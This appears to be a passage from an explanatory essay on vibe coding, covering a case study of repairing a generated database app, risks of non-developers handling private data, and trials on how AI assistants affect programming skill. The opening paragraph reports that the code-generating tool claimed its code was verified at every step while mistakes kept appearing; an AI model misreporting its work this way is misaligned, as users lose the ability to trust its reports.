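*Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging* (2026) describes how a non-developer, who did about 80% of the work, and a developer tested and repaired a database application that Google's tool had generated. At every step, the tool reported that its code was verified, but the two kept finding mistakes. The paper calls the final version bug-free, which testing can't establish. Because the developer did some of the work, it is also unclear how far the non-developer would have got alone.

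Whether such a project is low-stakes depends on small details. If the school-trip app only lists buses and departure times, staff can keep a printed copy, and an error means a few phone calls. If someone adds a field for children's allergies, an error could put a child in hospital, and a leak would expose medical data. Adding that field takes a one-sentence prompt and barely changes how the app looks. In Fawzy's survey, 28% of non-developers already used vibe coding for work, and 17% for software their work depends on.

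People who can't read code should therefore leave other people's private data and payments out of what they build, keep backups, and have a programmer look at the project before others depend on it. If they do, the worst outcome is usually a couple of days of wasted work.

### Who will be able to check?

A Hacker News commenter quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which using AI well takes an experienced engineer, but engineers have so far gained their experience without an AI doing the work for them.

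The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In it, 52 programmers, mostly junior, wrote two short programs with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterward, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it in its summary. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill most needed for checking code. The assistant's users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

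How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
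| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven who asked only about concepts ran into many errors but solved them on their own, and they scored about as well as the group without AI. The people who handed the checking to the AI were the slowest and scored the lowest. With so few people in each row, these numbers are only suggestive, and those who kept asking for repairs may have done so because they were struggling.

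Coding agents, which leave even less for the user to do, may have a stronger effect. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot whose snippets they had to adapt. The agent helped students finish the first task, but they understood their code less well and were unprepared to extend the site without an agent. Understanding was lowest among students who pasted in the instructions as prompts or accepted edits automatically. The agent's users knew they understood less but still preferred it.

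In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and those without it scored 69%, but the students without AI did better on a later quiz about the content. Right after the session, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. Recalling a line is different from finding a fault in it, but the participants in Oertel's experiment found many faults by remembering the original.

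All three experiments measured how well people learned something new. None tested whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have, which is the usual fear about eroding skills. The evidence for that loss is mostly opinion. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named declining skills as a risk, but nearly all of them also reported that AI helped them learn. The paper says that such answers don't establish a measurable change in ability.

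The supply of new programmers may be the larger problem. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, warns that companies that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. This warning assumes companies will still need as many people who can check code, but better proofs and automatic reviews could reduce that need. Even then, somebody would have to decide what the code must do, and people mostly learn how to do that by working on real systems.

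Judging by the trial, learners can probably avoid much of the loss by asking the assistant for explanations and fixing their own errors. A company can also set aside some work for practice. For example, a trainee could write a function such as `charge` by hand before seeing the agent's version, then look for faults that a colleague has planted in both versions.
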